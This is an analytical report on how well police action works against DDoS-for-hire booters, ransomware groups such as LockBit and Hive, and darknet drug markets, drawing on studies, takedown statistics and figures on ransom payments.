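Some of the researchers had helped police prepare the operation by testing and ranking booters. The University of Cambridge also notes that the FBI and the NCA had used the 2019 study to shape their strategies. The researchers therefore had some stake in a good result, though most of their findings were disappointing for the police.

Global attacks fell by an estimated 20–40% after the December seizures and recovered within about six weeks. The regression coefficients, converted to percentages, show how much the estimate depends on the source. Reflected attacks rely on the internet protocol UDP, while TCP attacks are less typical of DDoS-for-hire sites.

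| Source | December 2022 seizures | May 2023 seizures | Christmas 2021, no comparable seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | −39% | +27% | −37% |
| AmpPot | −43% | −33% | +24% |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks | −16% | +3% | −18% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP attacks | −1% | +3% | −20% |
| Booters' own counters | −13% | 0% | −9% |

All the December 2022 falls are statistically significant except the one in TCP attacks, but none of the May changes is. Vu and colleagues call the effect in May minimal, which is fair for most of the sources. The AmpPot result is less clear, because its margin of error runs from a fall of 58% to a rise of 9%.

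The Christmas figures are mixed evidence that the seizures reduced attacks. NETSCOUT recorded a slightly larger fall in UDP attacks at Christmas 2021, when there was no large takedown, than after the seizures a year later. But all four sources showed a significant fall in 2022, compared with two in 2021, so the seizures probably had some effect.

### How a booter can return in a day and lose most of its visitors

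An operator who loses a domain usually still has the website's code and the attack servers, and can buy a new domain for a few dollars. All 11 booters seized in May 2023 came back, half of them within 42 hours. Operators had also become faster at setting up replacement sites. In December 2022, the typical returning booter took eight hours to get from registering a new domain to running a working site. In May, the nine booters that had been seized before typically took one hour.

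Customers are harder to move to a new site. Their bookmarks now led to a police warning, and operators announced new addresses mainly on Telegram, where many customers may not have followed them. Three-quarters of visitors to seized domains tried only one, so many probably knew no alternative. A popular directory of booters closed after the December seizures. In 2024 the NCA sent Google at least 25 requests to remove booters from its search results, where they now rarely appear. Customers who found the new site often had to register again because operators had deleted their records for safety.

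This explains why visits to the revived sites stayed 80–90% below the old level, but not why attacks recovered. They recovered partly because the two largest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, kept operating through both rounds. New small booters supplied much of the recovery. Website visits are also a poor measure of heavy customers' activity, since resellers order attacks automatically. One customer's software, probably a reseller's, was still sending hundreds of requests a day to a seized domain months later. The visitors who disappeared may have been mostly casual users who launched few attacks.

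### The NCA's fake booters

The NCA set up its fake booters before the December seizures so that customers looking for a replacement would find them. Dutch police had run the darknet market Hansa to collect evidence, but the NCA mainly wanted customers to distrust every booter. *Taking Down Booters*, the research team's summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, calls the suspicion that police might run the next site a powerful deterrent.

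The fake sites received only 7,001 visits in two months, whereas the booters seized in December had been getting at least 20,000 a day. Visits to the fake sites peaked on 30 December and had almost stopped about a week later. The NCA may have reached more people by revealing the scheme in March 2023. Some HackForums users did warn each other about police traps, but the NCA's own posts there prompted much of the discussion. There is little evidence that distrust kept many customers away.

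### Whether repetition builds a lasting effect

If every round of seizures reduced attacks for six weeks, police would need eight or nine rounds a year to keep them down continuously. Operation PowerOFF, the international campaign against booters that began with the Webstresser takedown, has carried out far fewer.

In December 2024 police in 15 countries seized 27 booters and arrested three administrators in France and Germany, according to the National Crime Agency. In May 2025 Polish police arrested four people suspected of running six booters, and US authorities seized nine domains. The April 2026 round involved 21 countries and led to 53 domain seizures, 25 search warrants and four arrests, according to CERT-EU.

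The larger change is in how police treat customers. In 2015 British police visited about 50 people who had registered with a booter called LizardStresser. After closing Webstresser, police worked through a list of its 151,000 registered users, according to Verdict. In April 2026 police sent more than 75,000 warnings, using seized databases. The Hacker News (2026) reports that these databases covered more than three million accounts. The number of offenders is lower, since one person can open several accounts and some people register without ever buying an attack.

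Europol says the operation is now in a "prevention phase". According to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026), this phase includes search advertisements, the removal of more than 100 web addresses from search results, and warnings on the blockchains that customers use for payment. The British campaign is a good reason to try advertisements, but its effect ended when the advertisements stopped, so police would probably have to keep paying for them.

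A single seizure can achieve little. The DDoS-for-hire site NightmareStresser lost a domain to seizure in 2022 but was still operating almost four years later. When the Justice Department seized it again in September 2026, officials wouldn't say whether anyone had been arrested.

Some evidence is more encouraging, but it is weak. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, reports that Link11, which sells DDoS protection, counted 42% fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026, though the largest attacks were more intense than before. The April round came more than halfway through that period. Link11's figure also covers only organisations, whereas Collier and colleagues cite research in which 98% of the British victims of reflected attacks were home users.

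Repeated police action has made booters harder to find, advertise and pay for. Vu and colleagues argue that it would be a real gain if DDoS attacks became the work of a few skilled people instead of a cheap service for teenagers. This aim is reasonable, but in their data attack numbers recovered even though the revived sites had lost most of their visitors.

### How long the response took

In March 2013, someone leaked the database of twBooter, a DDoS-for-hire site (or "booter"). It recorded more than 48,000 attacks in less than two months.

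The first major police action came 29 months later, in August 2015, when British police arrested six LizardStresser customers. Police first seized a large group of booters at once in December 2018, after 69 months. The first measured reduction in harm came after 43 months, following the closure of HackForums' booter section. Harm may have fallen earlier, but the researchers modelled attacks only from June 2016.

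Britain had amended the Computer Misuse Act in 2006, years before the leak, to make clear that it covered flooding attacks, so no new law was needed. Even so, booter operators interviewed in 2014 were not worried about the police.

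## Ransomware: disrupting groups that work from safe countries

Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays for the key. Since about 2019, most attackers have also copied the files first and threatened to publish them on a leak site. Victims pay about 5.5 times as much when attackers have taken data, according to earlier research by Meurs and colleagues.

Police can often arrest the people who run or use booters, but the leaders of the largest ransomware groups mostly live in Russia, out of reach of Western police. Police have therefore had to look for ways to damage these groups' business while their leaders stay free.

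### How an attack works and where police can act

Most large ransomware groups rent out their software. Developers write the malware and run the websites where their partners, called affiliates, prepare attacks, negotiate and publish stolen data. The affiliates carry out the attacks and keep most of the money. LockBit, for years the largest group, took 20% of each ransom. Many affiliates buy network access from sellers who specialise in breaking in and go no further. Launderers turn the cryptocurrency ransoms into cash.

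| Step | Who does it | What police can do |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | Access sellers, affiliates | Take down the malware they use, warn the company |
| Copying and locking files | Affiliates, with rented software | Obtain the keys, release a free decryptor |
| Negotiating and threatening to publish | Affiliates, on the group's websites | Seize the sites, expose the users |
| Collecting and laundering the ransom | Launderers, exchanges | Trace and seize the money, sanction or fine exchanges |

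Ransom payments are easier to trace than they may seem. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, collects reports of suspicious payments from banks and exchanges. About 97% of the payments in its *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) were in bitcoin, whose transactions anyone can follow. FinCEN fined the exchange BTC-e as early as July 2017.

Police have had less success at the first step. According to Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), access sellers received at least $14 million in 2025, while ransom payments totaled about $820 million. The average price of access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. If campaigns such as Operation Endgame had made access scarce, the price should have risen. But access with administrator rights is still expensive,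 and the cheap offers may be poor quality.

Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, also found that ransom payments tend to rise in the 30 days after unusually large payments to access sellers. That might give police some warning, though not everyone who buys access is planning a ransomware attack.

### Why police turned from arrest to disruption

Russia doesn't extradite its citizens and never joined the Convention on Cybercrime. Ransomware groups there avoid trouble at home by sparing local victims. Much of their malware checks a computer's language settings and stops if it finds Russian. In leaked chats, members of one group, Yanluowang, planned attacks on critical infrastructure but excluded the former Soviet Union.

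Russia has made one large exception. In January 2022, after months of American pressure, its security service arrested 14 alleged members of REvil, a group that had attacked more than a thousand companies through the software firm Kaseya. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation ended. Russian courts later convicted several of the men, mainly of payment-card offences.

If a safe country won't arrest a suspect, police have to wait for the suspect to travel, or find group members who live elsewhere. Polish officers arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian affiliate of REvil, at the border in October 2021, and an American judge sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison. Ukraine took part in 6 of the 29 interventions that Meurs and colleagues collected, although it isn't among the ten most attacked countries.

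Sanctions don't require an arrest, but they have usually come late. In four of the five cases in the same study, the group had already stopped or changed its name. Governments imposed sanctions on members of Conti, for example, six months to a year after it closed. More recently, they have sanctioned companies that rent servers to criminals. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* lists Zservers and AEZA Group among the targets of 2025. Targeting hosting companies seems a better use of sanctions, since a hosting company serves many groups and can't change its name as easily as a gang can.

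### From CryptoLocker to Hive

CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, combined encryption that victims couldn't break with payment in bitcoin. By April 2014 it had infected more than 200,000 computers. It spread through the GameOver Zeus botnet, so the operation against that botnet in June 2014 stopped CryptoLocker too. Two security companies then offered victims free decryption keys. By then other criminals were already spreading CryptoWall, a close imitation.

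Ransomware became a national security matter in the United States in May 2021, when an affiliate of the group DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline. The company shut a pipeline that carried nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast, and paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. Within a month the FBI had seized 63.7 of them from a wallet whose key it had obtained, but bitcoin had fallen and they were worth only $2.3 million. Dutch police froze part of a ransom that Maastricht University paid in 2019, and by the time they returned it, that part was worth more than the whole ransom had been when the university paid it.

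DarkSide's leak site went offline six days after the attack. Meurs and colleagues couldn't establish whether police had taken it down or the group had staged the shutdown to hide a change of name. They think the group's members continued as BlackMatter, BlackCat, or both.

The FBI handled Hive more patiently. Its agents got into the group's network in July 2022 and spent about six months quietly passing decryption keys to more than 300 organisations under attack. In January 2023 they seized the group's servers with German and Dutch police, and Hive never listed another victim. The FBI estimated that it had spared victims $130 million in ransom demands. The true saving must be smaller, because many victims would have refused to pay. Coveware, which negotiates for victims, found that only 37% paid in the last quarter of 2022. At that rate, and if those victims had paid in full, the saving would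 have been about $48 million.

This method requires police to watch attacks happen without revealing themselves, and they can't help victims they don't know about. But unlike seizing a website, it benefits victims even if the group later recovers.

### Operation Cronos against LockBit

By early 2024 LockBit was responsible for a quarter of the world's ransomware attacks, according to the National Crime Agency (NCA). SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) reports that the group had extorted more than $500 million from over 2,500 organisations.

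The NCA, the FBI and their partners got into LockBit's systems and copied its source code and records. *NCA leads global operation to disrupt 'world's most harmful cybercrime group'* (Jacques, 2024) reports that the NCA boasted of having "hacked the hackers". LockBit's sites went down on 19 February 2024. Police then reopened the leak site to publish information about the group, as Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* describes. They imitated the site's original design, including the countdown clocks that had threatened victims. Affiliates who logged in found a message from the police. Officers in Poland and Ukraine arrested two people.

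Affiliates have to trust the group with their share of the ransom and with information that could send them to prison. Police therefore exposed nearly 200 affiliates and showed that LockBit had broken its promises, including by keeping stolen data that victims had paid it to delete. Many lawyers and consultants had been advising clients to pay because LockBit seemed to have a commercial reason to keep its word. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) argues from this case that nobody could ever have checked that assumption.

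LockBit's leader opened a new site within five days, but the NCA found that he had padded it with old victims and other groups' attacks. By May the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69, and LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain were down 73%. That month, the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Khoroshev, the alleged leader. In May 2025 an unknown hacker published the group's new affiliate database, which probably made recruitment harder.

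The group launched a new version, LockBit 5.0, in September 2025 and asked new affiliates for a deposit of about $500. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) counted 163 LockBit victims in the first quarter of 2026, the fourth-highest of any group. That was 8% of all listings, compared with 20–30% before the takedown. The count was 85 in January, 33 in February and 45 in March. The January figure may include attacks the group had saved up for the launch, and Check Point warns that some listings may be recycled or invented.

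LockBit's activity has been erratic since then. IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026) counted 26 and 33 claims by the group in two consecutive weeks of June, but four to ten a week from early August. In August, LockBit claimed to have breached US Bank, but the bank told reporters it saw no sign of a break-in, according to SC Media's *US Bank investigates LockBit ransomware claims of data breach* (2026).

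After police exposed LockBit, it took almost two years to rejoin the leading ransomware groups, and it hasn't regained its old share. Booter attacks recovered from the December 2022 domain seizures in about six weeks. A booter's customer risks $20 on a site that may be fake, whereas a ransomware affiliate who chooses the wrong group can lose a large ransom or go to prison. Exposure therefore probably damaged LockBit much more than a domain seizure damages a booter.

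Some of the harm moved elsewhere. Americans made up more than half of LockBit's victims before the takedown but only 21% in early 2026. By then, the group accounted for 37% of all listings in Mexico and 31% in Brazil. LockBit may be avoiding the countries that pursued it, or its new affiliates may work in different places. Affiliates also moved to rivals. The founder of The Gentlemen, now one of the largest groups, had worked with LockBit and others before quarrelling with another group, Qilin, over a commission of about $48,000.

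The action against BlackCat, two months before Cronos, went worse. The FBI seized the group's leak site in December 2023 and gave decryption keys to hundreds of victims, but BlackCat briefly took the site back and told affiliates they could now attack hospitals. In February 2024 an affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system. The company paid $22 million. BlackCat's leaders kept the affiliate's share, put up a fake police notice and disappeared.

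### What happened after 29 interventions

*What To Do Against Ransomware?* (Meurs et al., 2024) is the only systematic comparison of the available measures. The researchers obtained a record of 12,250 victims listed by 134 groups between December 2019 and 4 March 2024. They searched for every arrest, sanction, cryptocurrency freeze, free decryptor and leak-site takedown aimed at those groups, and found 29. In 12 of these cases the group had already stopped or changed its name, so only 17 of the interventions could have had any effect.

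| Intervention | Stopped | Continued | New name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak-site takedown, alone or with other measures | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Arrest alone | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Free decryptor alone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sanctions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen cryptocurrency | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 2 |

Takedowns look the most effective. Groups stopped after 5 of 8 interventions that included a takedown and after 2 of 9 that didn't. Nine of the 13 experts whom the researchers interviewed thought that seizing a leak site was mostly symbolic, and the numbers are too small to prove them wrong. Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples, gives a 15% or so probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large.

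The 17 cases also involve fewer than 17 groups. LockBit and Cl0p each appear twice among those that continued. Egregor's end counts twice as a success, once for the arrest of its affiliates and once for the takedown six days later. DarkSide counts as stopped, although the study elsewhere lists it among groups that took new names. Reclassifying it would reduce the successful takedowns to four out of eight.

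Meurs and colleagues tested whether the share of groups that stopped was greater than zero, and found that it was. But ransomware groups often close on their own, so zero is the wrong baseline. The study cites an estimate that the average strain lasted only 70 days in 2022. To credit the police, we would need to know how many similar groups closed in the same period without any intervention.

The finding that surviving groups had fewer victims afterwards is weaker still. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the data end two weeks after Operation Cronos, the takedown of LockBit. LockBit had 1,574 victims in the roughly twenty months before the takedown and 19 in the two weeks after it. BlackCat counts as having continued because it disappeared just after the data ended. Some groups that the researchers could follow for longer grew. Cl0p, for example, listed 66 victims before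 the arrests of June 2021 and 464 after them.

The study ends with advice that police should act often and on a small scale. That may be good advice, particularly given what exposure did to LockBit, but the study did not compare frequent small actions with rare large ones.

### Ransomware code that outlives its makers

Disrupting a group doesn't remove its software from circulation. Hunters International appeared about nine months after the FBI shut down Hive, using much of Hive's code, which it said it had bought. Meurs and colleagues accept that this was a sale to a separate group, so they don't count Hunters International as Hive under a new name, though the distinction makes little difference to the hospitals and factories attacked next.

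Leaks spread code further than sales do. The group Babuk broke up in 2021 after attacking the police department in Washington, D.C., and its full source code appeared on a forum that September. By May 2023 the security company SentinelOne had found ten ransomware families built on that code. Conti's code leaked in 2022 after the group declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and hackers hostile to Russia used the code against Russian organisations.

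In September 2022 someone leaked the program LockBit's affiliates used to build their ransomware. The security company Kaspersky later examined 396 LockBit samples and traced 312 to leaked builders. Within days of Operation Cronos, attackers were using ransomware made with the leaked builder. They needed no account with LockBit, so the loss of its servers didn't affect them.

As with Mirai, nobody can take back the published code, but the code was never the hardest part of the business. Someone with a free copy still has to break into a company, persuade it to pay and launder the money, and police can interfere with each of these steps. Newcomers also make mistakes. Chainalysis describes a strain called VolkLocker whose faulty encryption let some victims recover their files for free. But mistakes can also hurt victims. A bug in Obscura, another new strain, destroys files larger than one gigabyte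 even if the victim pays.

Independent attackers are now common enough to limit what police can achieve by disrupting a ransomware brand. Coveware classed 17% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026 as "lone wolf", more than it attributed to any single group.

### Total payments

Disrupting individual groups would matter less if other groups collected the money instead. Chainalysis and FinCEN both publish figures on ransomware payments. Chainalysis adds up payments to cryptocurrency wallets it has linked to ransomware, wherever the victim is, while FinCEN relies on reports that financial institutions file under American law.

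| Year | Chainalysis, worldwide | FinCEN, payments | FinCEN, incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million | nearly $1.2 billion (by filing date) | 1,403 |
| 2022 | $567 million | about $620 million | 1,206 |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | 1,512 |
| 2024 | $892 million | $734 million | 1,476 |
| 2025 | $820 million | not yet published | not yet published |

The Chainalysis figures for 2021 to 2023 are early estimates, taken from IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story*, and Chainalysis later raised some of them. Orrick's *FinCEN reports significant increase in ransomware-related BSA filings in 2021* (2022) gives the FinCEN total for 2021. The 2022 figure is calculated from FinCEN's statement that payments rose 77% in 2023. It doesn't fit well with FinCEN's total of just over $2.1 billion for 2022 to 2024, because the table's figures for those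 years add up to about $2.45 billion. FinCEN's totals also include attempted payments.

Both sources show a dip in 2022, a record in 2023 and a fall in 2024. crypto.news' *Ransomware cashouts down 35% as victims snub demand* gives Chainalysis's first estimate of that fall as 35%, and FinCEN's figures work out to 33%. The two methods are very different, so the fall is probably real.

The reported 8% fall in 2025 is much less certain, and it's safer to say that ransom payments were flat. The 8% figure compares a first estimate for 2025 with a figure for 2024 that Chainalysis had already revised upwards. Chainalysis's first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, and its first estimate for 2025 was about 1% higher. It expects the final 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million.

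Attacks claimed on leak sites rose by 50% in the same year, but the incident-response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied other groups' lists. Ransomware complaints to the FBI also rose, from 3,156 in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025, according to *FBI: Cyber fraud surges to $17.6 billion in losses* (Matishak, 2026). Those complaints listed only $32 million in losses, which shows how little victims tell the police.

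Attacks have stayed high in 2026. Check Point counted 2,122 listings in the first quarter, 7% fewer than a year earlier. Excluding Cl0p, which had listed hundreds of victims of a single software flaw in early 2025, the count rose 5%. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 6,256 listings in the first half of the year. Police have evidently not reduced the number of attacks and have, at most, helped to reduce what attackers earn from each one.

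### Police action, backups or refusal to pay

The drop in ransomware payments in 2024 is the best evidence that policing worked, because it followed the operations against BlackCat and LockBit. FinCEN's data support this explanation. Incidents fell by only 2%, so almost the whole decline came from smaller payments, as the average reported payment dropped from about $730,000 to $500,000. BlackCat had averaged about $1.1 million per incident over the three years and LockBit about $700,000, while Akira, which kept going, averaged about $320,000. Losing the two groups that collected the most would produce roughly this pattern. But police can't take all the credit, because BlackCat's leaders also chose to cheat their affiliate and leave.

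The dip in ransom payments in 2022 is weaker evidence that police action works. It came before the Hive takedown and the operations against BlackCat and LockBit, and the war in Ukraine had disrupted groups with members on both sides. Payments then nearly doubled in 2023.

More victims began refusing to pay well before the big police operations. In Coveware's cases, about 85% of victims paid in 2019, according to Briefly's *No one pays ransomware demands anymore*, and by the end of 2022 that had fallen to 37%. Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* reports a rate of 23% in the third quarter of 2025. The rate reached a new low in the second quarter of 2026, when only 15% of victims paid if the attackers had stolen data without locking anything. Police probably contributed to the later part of this decline, since Operation Cronos proved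 to victims that attackers may keep stolen data even after being paid to delete it.

Chainalysis's own payment rate is harder to trust. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives the rate as 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. If the number of payments had fallen by 8% in 2025, as their total value did, while attacks rose by 50%, the rate would have been about 39%. The number of payments must have fallen much further, or Chainalysis must have changed what it counts. The median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556 in the same year, which fits either explanation.

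The evidence is mixed on whether better backups explain much of the refusal to pay. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organisations that had suffered an attack. Of those whose data the attackers had locked, 66% used backups to recover, up from 54% in the previous report but below the 73% of 2022. The share that paid was 48%, compared with 26% in 2020. Sophos sells security products, though that gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate payments. Its sample covers organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, while Coveware sees only victims who hire a negotiator.

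The Sophos surveys offer more support for another explanation, which is better defence. Attackers locked data in 76% of attacks in the 2023 report but only 56% in the 2026 report, so organisations seem to have become better at stopping attacks before that point. Together with refusal to pay, this probably explains most of why payments stayed flat in 2025 while claimed attacks rose sharply. Police action had its clearest effect in 2024, on the groups that collected the most.

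### How long the response took

The lags run from September 2013, when CryptoLocker appeared. FinCEN's first ransomware reports also date from that year.

| Lag to | Months | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First major police action | 9 | Operation against GameOver Zeus and CryptoLocker, June 2014 |
| First law written for the problem | 36 | California's ransomware offence, September 2016 |
| First measured reduction in harm | 100 | Start of the fall in yearly payments, January 2022 |

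A stricter test would count only a fall that police plausibly caused. By that test, the lag was 125 months, ending with Operation Cronos in February 2024. The short police lag also overstates how quickly police adapted, because CryptoLocker happened to depend on a botnet that the FBI was already pursuing.

California's law mattered little because demanding money for stolen or locked data was already extortion. Congress passed a more useful law in March 2022, after 102 months, requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report ransom payments within 24 hours. But that requirement couldn't take effect until the government had written detailed rules.

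## Darknet markets: closures and where buyers and sellers went

A darknet market is a website where sellers offer illegal goods, mostly drugs, to buyers they never meet. Its operators usually sell nothing and take a commission on each sale. Since 2013, police have closed several of the largest markets, and operators have shut down many others and stolen their users' money. Most payments were in bitcoin, so researchers could trace where users went next.

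### How a market works

Darknet markets run on Tor, an anonymising network. Buyers pay in bitcoin or, increasingly, in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to be hard to trace. The market holds each payment in escrow until the buyer confirms the package has arrived. Buyers then review the seller. A seller with hundreds of good reviews attracts more customers and has a lot to lose by cheating, so strangers can trade even though neither can take the other to court.

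Many sellers also publish a PGP key, which lets customers send them encrypted messages. After a market closes, a seller can use the same key to prove on another site that they are the person who used the old name. According to *Early warning signals for predicting cryptomarket vendor success using dark net forum networks* (2023), the sellers who move to a new market under their old identity are mainly successful ones with good reputations.

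Escrow protects buyers from sellers, but both often have to trust the market's operators with the money. In an exit scam, the operators shut the site without warning and keep whatever is in escrow.

### How police found the operators

Police have often found the operators of darknet markets through careless acts from before the markets became famous, and have seldom needed to break Tor. In early 2011 Ross Ulbricht, who created Silk Road, advertised it on forums as "altoid", and later that year he used the same name in a post that gave his email address. FBI agents arrested him in a San Francisco library in October 2013 while he was logged in as the site's administrator. Alexandre Cazes, who ran AlphaBay from Thailand, had exposed his personal email address in the welcome messages sent to early users.

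Payments exposed others, including the operator of Incognito, a market that closed in March 2024. He had moved its profits to an exchange account opened with his own driving licence. Monero makes this kind of tracing harder but doesn't rule it out. Archetyp, a large drug market, relied on Monero, yet Europol credited its 2025 closure to years of financial tracing, according to Catenaa's *Europol Shuts Down Archetyp Market in Major Dark Web Sting*.

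Courts have not always examined how police found a server. The FBI said that Silk Road's login page had leaked the address of its server in Iceland. Several security experts doubted this account, but the judge never tested it because Ulbricht wouldn't say that the server was his, and so couldn't argue that the search had violated his privacy.

In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found a weakness in Tor that let them identify some users, and investigators obtained the results by subpoena. Two years later, a judge ruled that a defendant who had worked for Silk Road 2 had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his internet address.

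### Which markets police closed and which operators robbed

| Market | Open | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | January 2011 to October 2013 | Police |
| Sheep Marketplace | February to November 2013 | Exit scam |
| Silk Road 2 | November 2013 to November 2014 | Police |
| Evolution | January 2014 to March 2015 | Exit scam |
| AlphaBay | December 2014 to July 2017 | Police |
| Hansa | March 2014 to July 2017 | Police, who first ran it themselves |
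| Dream Market | late 2013 to April 2019 | Operators closed it voluntarily |
| Wall Street Market | September 2016 to May 2019 | Police, during an apparent exit scam |
| Empire | February 2018 to August 2020 | Exit scam |
| Hydra | November 2015 to April 2022 | Police |
| Archetyp | 2020 to June 2025 | Police |
| Abacus | 2021 to July 2025 | Probably an exit scam |

Silk Road's successor opened about a month after the FBI closed the original. A judge sentenced Silk Road's founder, Ross Ulbricht, to life in prison in 2015, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2025. Two federal agents who worked on the investigation went to prison for stealing bitcoin during it.

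Hydra served Russia and its neighbours. Its sellers avoided the post by hiding drugs in parks or behind walls and sending buyers the location. German police seized its servers and about €23 million in bitcoin in April 2022. In December 2024 a Moscow court sentenced Hydra's founder to life in prison. That is harsher than Russia has usually been with ransomware groups, probably because Hydra sold drugs to Russians.

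Before police shut it down, the darknet market Archetyp had around 3,200 sellers and more than 600,000 users, who had traded drugs worth at least €250 million (Riehle, 2025, *Darknet Trading Platform 'Archetyp Market' Shut Down*). Spanish police arrested its German administrator. About 300 officers took part in the operation and also pursued leading sellers in Sweden (HSToday, *Europe-Wide Takedown Hits Longest-Standing Dark Web Drug Market, Europol Says*). Another market, Abacus, disappeared the following month, and its users moved to markets such as TorZon, according to Chainalysis findings summarised by MEXC.

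The two kinds of closure can overlap. The South China Morning Post reported that Wall Street Market's owners seemed about to leave with more than $14 million held in escrow when police seized the site. When a market vanishes, its users often can't tell whether police or thieves are responsible, and in 2017 police took advantage of that.

### Where users went after 24 closures

The most thorough study of displacement, *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019), followed bitcoin payments through 31 markets from June 2011 to July 2019. The public ledger shows addresses without names, so Chainalysis grouped the addresses that seemed to belong to one user, for example because a single payment drew on several of them. It then worked out which groups belonged to markets. The data covered 133 million transactions among about 38 million users.

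In that period, 24 of the markets closed: 12 through exit scams, nine through police raids and three voluntarily. (The study's own list of markets shows 11 exit scams and ten raids.) Total trade dropped after each closure and recovered within nine days on average, with a median of three.

Five days after a closure, the number of returning users dealing with another market was 85% of the expected number, where a returning user is someone active that day who had also been active in the previous week. On average, 66% of those who moved went to the same market within a week, usually a large one that already shared many users with the closed market. One would expect this even without any planning, because a large market offers more sellers and more reviews, and public directories list which sites are working.

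The users who moved were also the bigger traders. The median user who moved had exchanged about $3,900 in all, compared with about $390 for the median user who didn't. A closure therefore drives away mainly people who account for little of the trade. The booter seizures of December 2022 had a similar result.

The nine-day figure comes from an indicator that stock traders use to detect when a trend has turned, by comparing a 12-week average with a 26-week one. "Recovered" may therefore mean that trade had begun to grow again, not that it was back at its old level. The figure also covers both police raids and exit scams, and ElBahrawy and colleagues leave possible differences between them to later research.

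Three of the six researchers worked for Chainalysis, which sells tracing services to police and supplied the data. Outsiders can't check how the company assigned addresses to markets, though its involvement doesn't point to an obvious bias in either direction. The data also leave out trade in Monero.

Earlier studies had less consistent findings. ElBahrawy and colleagues cite one study of 12 markets that found the effect of takedowns mixed at best, and another that found that Operation Onymous, a large police operation in November 2014, affected drug supply and demand but not prices.

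### Operation Bayonet

In 2017 Dutch police and the FBI tried to take advantage of users' movement to other markets when one closes. If most users move to the same market, police can be waiting there.

The Dutch investigation of Hansa began with a tip about its server's location. IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018) attributes the tip to Bitdefender, a security company. About a year later, German police arrested Hansa's administrators, and on 20 June 2017 Dutch officers secretly took over the site from servers in Lithuania. They switched off the encryption of private messages so they could read the addresses that buyers sent to sellers.

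The FBI took AlphaBay offline about two weeks later. AlphaBay was by far the larger site, with more than 200,000 buyers and 40,000 sellers by the US government's count. The FBI said nothing, and many users assumed AlphaBay's operators had shut the site and stolen their money. So many of them moved to Hansa that the Dutch officers temporarily stopped accepting new members. On 20 July the officers closed Hansa, and both agencies announced their operations. Dutch police said they had obtained the addresses of 10,000 users, according to Reason's *Five Lessons from the Hansa and AlphaBay Busts*.

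The plan had a moral drawback, because for nearly a month police ran a site where people sold drugs. The officers banned fentanyl sales but could intercept only some of the packages of other drugs. The entrapment objection is weaker than it may appear, because Hansa's users had come to buy drugs anyway and police didn't need to tempt them. The FBI soon tried the idea on a larger scale with ANOM, a phone network it secretly controlled.

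### The 220 new sellers at Dream Market

After Hansa closed, Dream Market became the largest site. Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, examined all 220 sellers who joined its forum between 1 July and 1 September 2017. They looked up each one in Grams, a search engine for darknet markets that linked accounts sharing a username or PGP key.

About half of the sellers had come from AlphaBay, 2% from Hansa and 8% from both, and the remaining 40% had no traceable past. (The study's text gives AlphaBay's share as 40%, but its chart and its count of 131 traceable sellers both imply 50%.) Of the 131, two-thirds had kept both their username and their key, 20% had changed only the key, and 8% only the username. The other 6% had changed both but could still be traced.

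Sellers from AlphaBay arrived in large numbers straight after it closed. Arrivals from Hansa stopped from about 22 July, just after police revealed that they had been running the market, while the number of sellers with no known history kept rising. Van Wegberg and Verburgh think many of these were Hansa sellers who had given up their old names, and they call the operation potentially game-changing.

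Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Some of the sellers with no known history were surely real newcomers, and the study doesn't say how many joined Dream Market in an ordinary month. Hansa was also a small market before AlphaBay closed, so few sellers would be likely to come from it. The data end about six weeks after the operation, too soon to know whether anyone gave up selling.

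Bradley and Stringhini (2019) compared Reddit discussions of Bayonet with those of Operation Hyperion, an earlier international action against market users. Bayonet produced more discussion and seemed to have more impact. But people who post anxiously about the police may still keep buying on the markets.

### Why lost reputations don't mean lost trade

A seller who abandons an old name loses the valuable reviews attached to it, but buyers still want drugs and can get them from someone else. Suppose 100 sellers each sell $10,000 worth of drugs a month, and an operation like Bayonet leads 40 of them to start again under new names. With no reviews, each of the 40 sells half as much as before, so together they lose $200,000 a month in sales. If their customers spend that money with the other 60 sellers, those sellers gain $200,000 a month and total sales stay at $1 million.

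New reviews also accumulate quickly. When one of the two leading markets closed unexpectedly in 2015, sellers who had to open new accounts on the other cut their prices by up to 9%. The discount disappeared within about three months.

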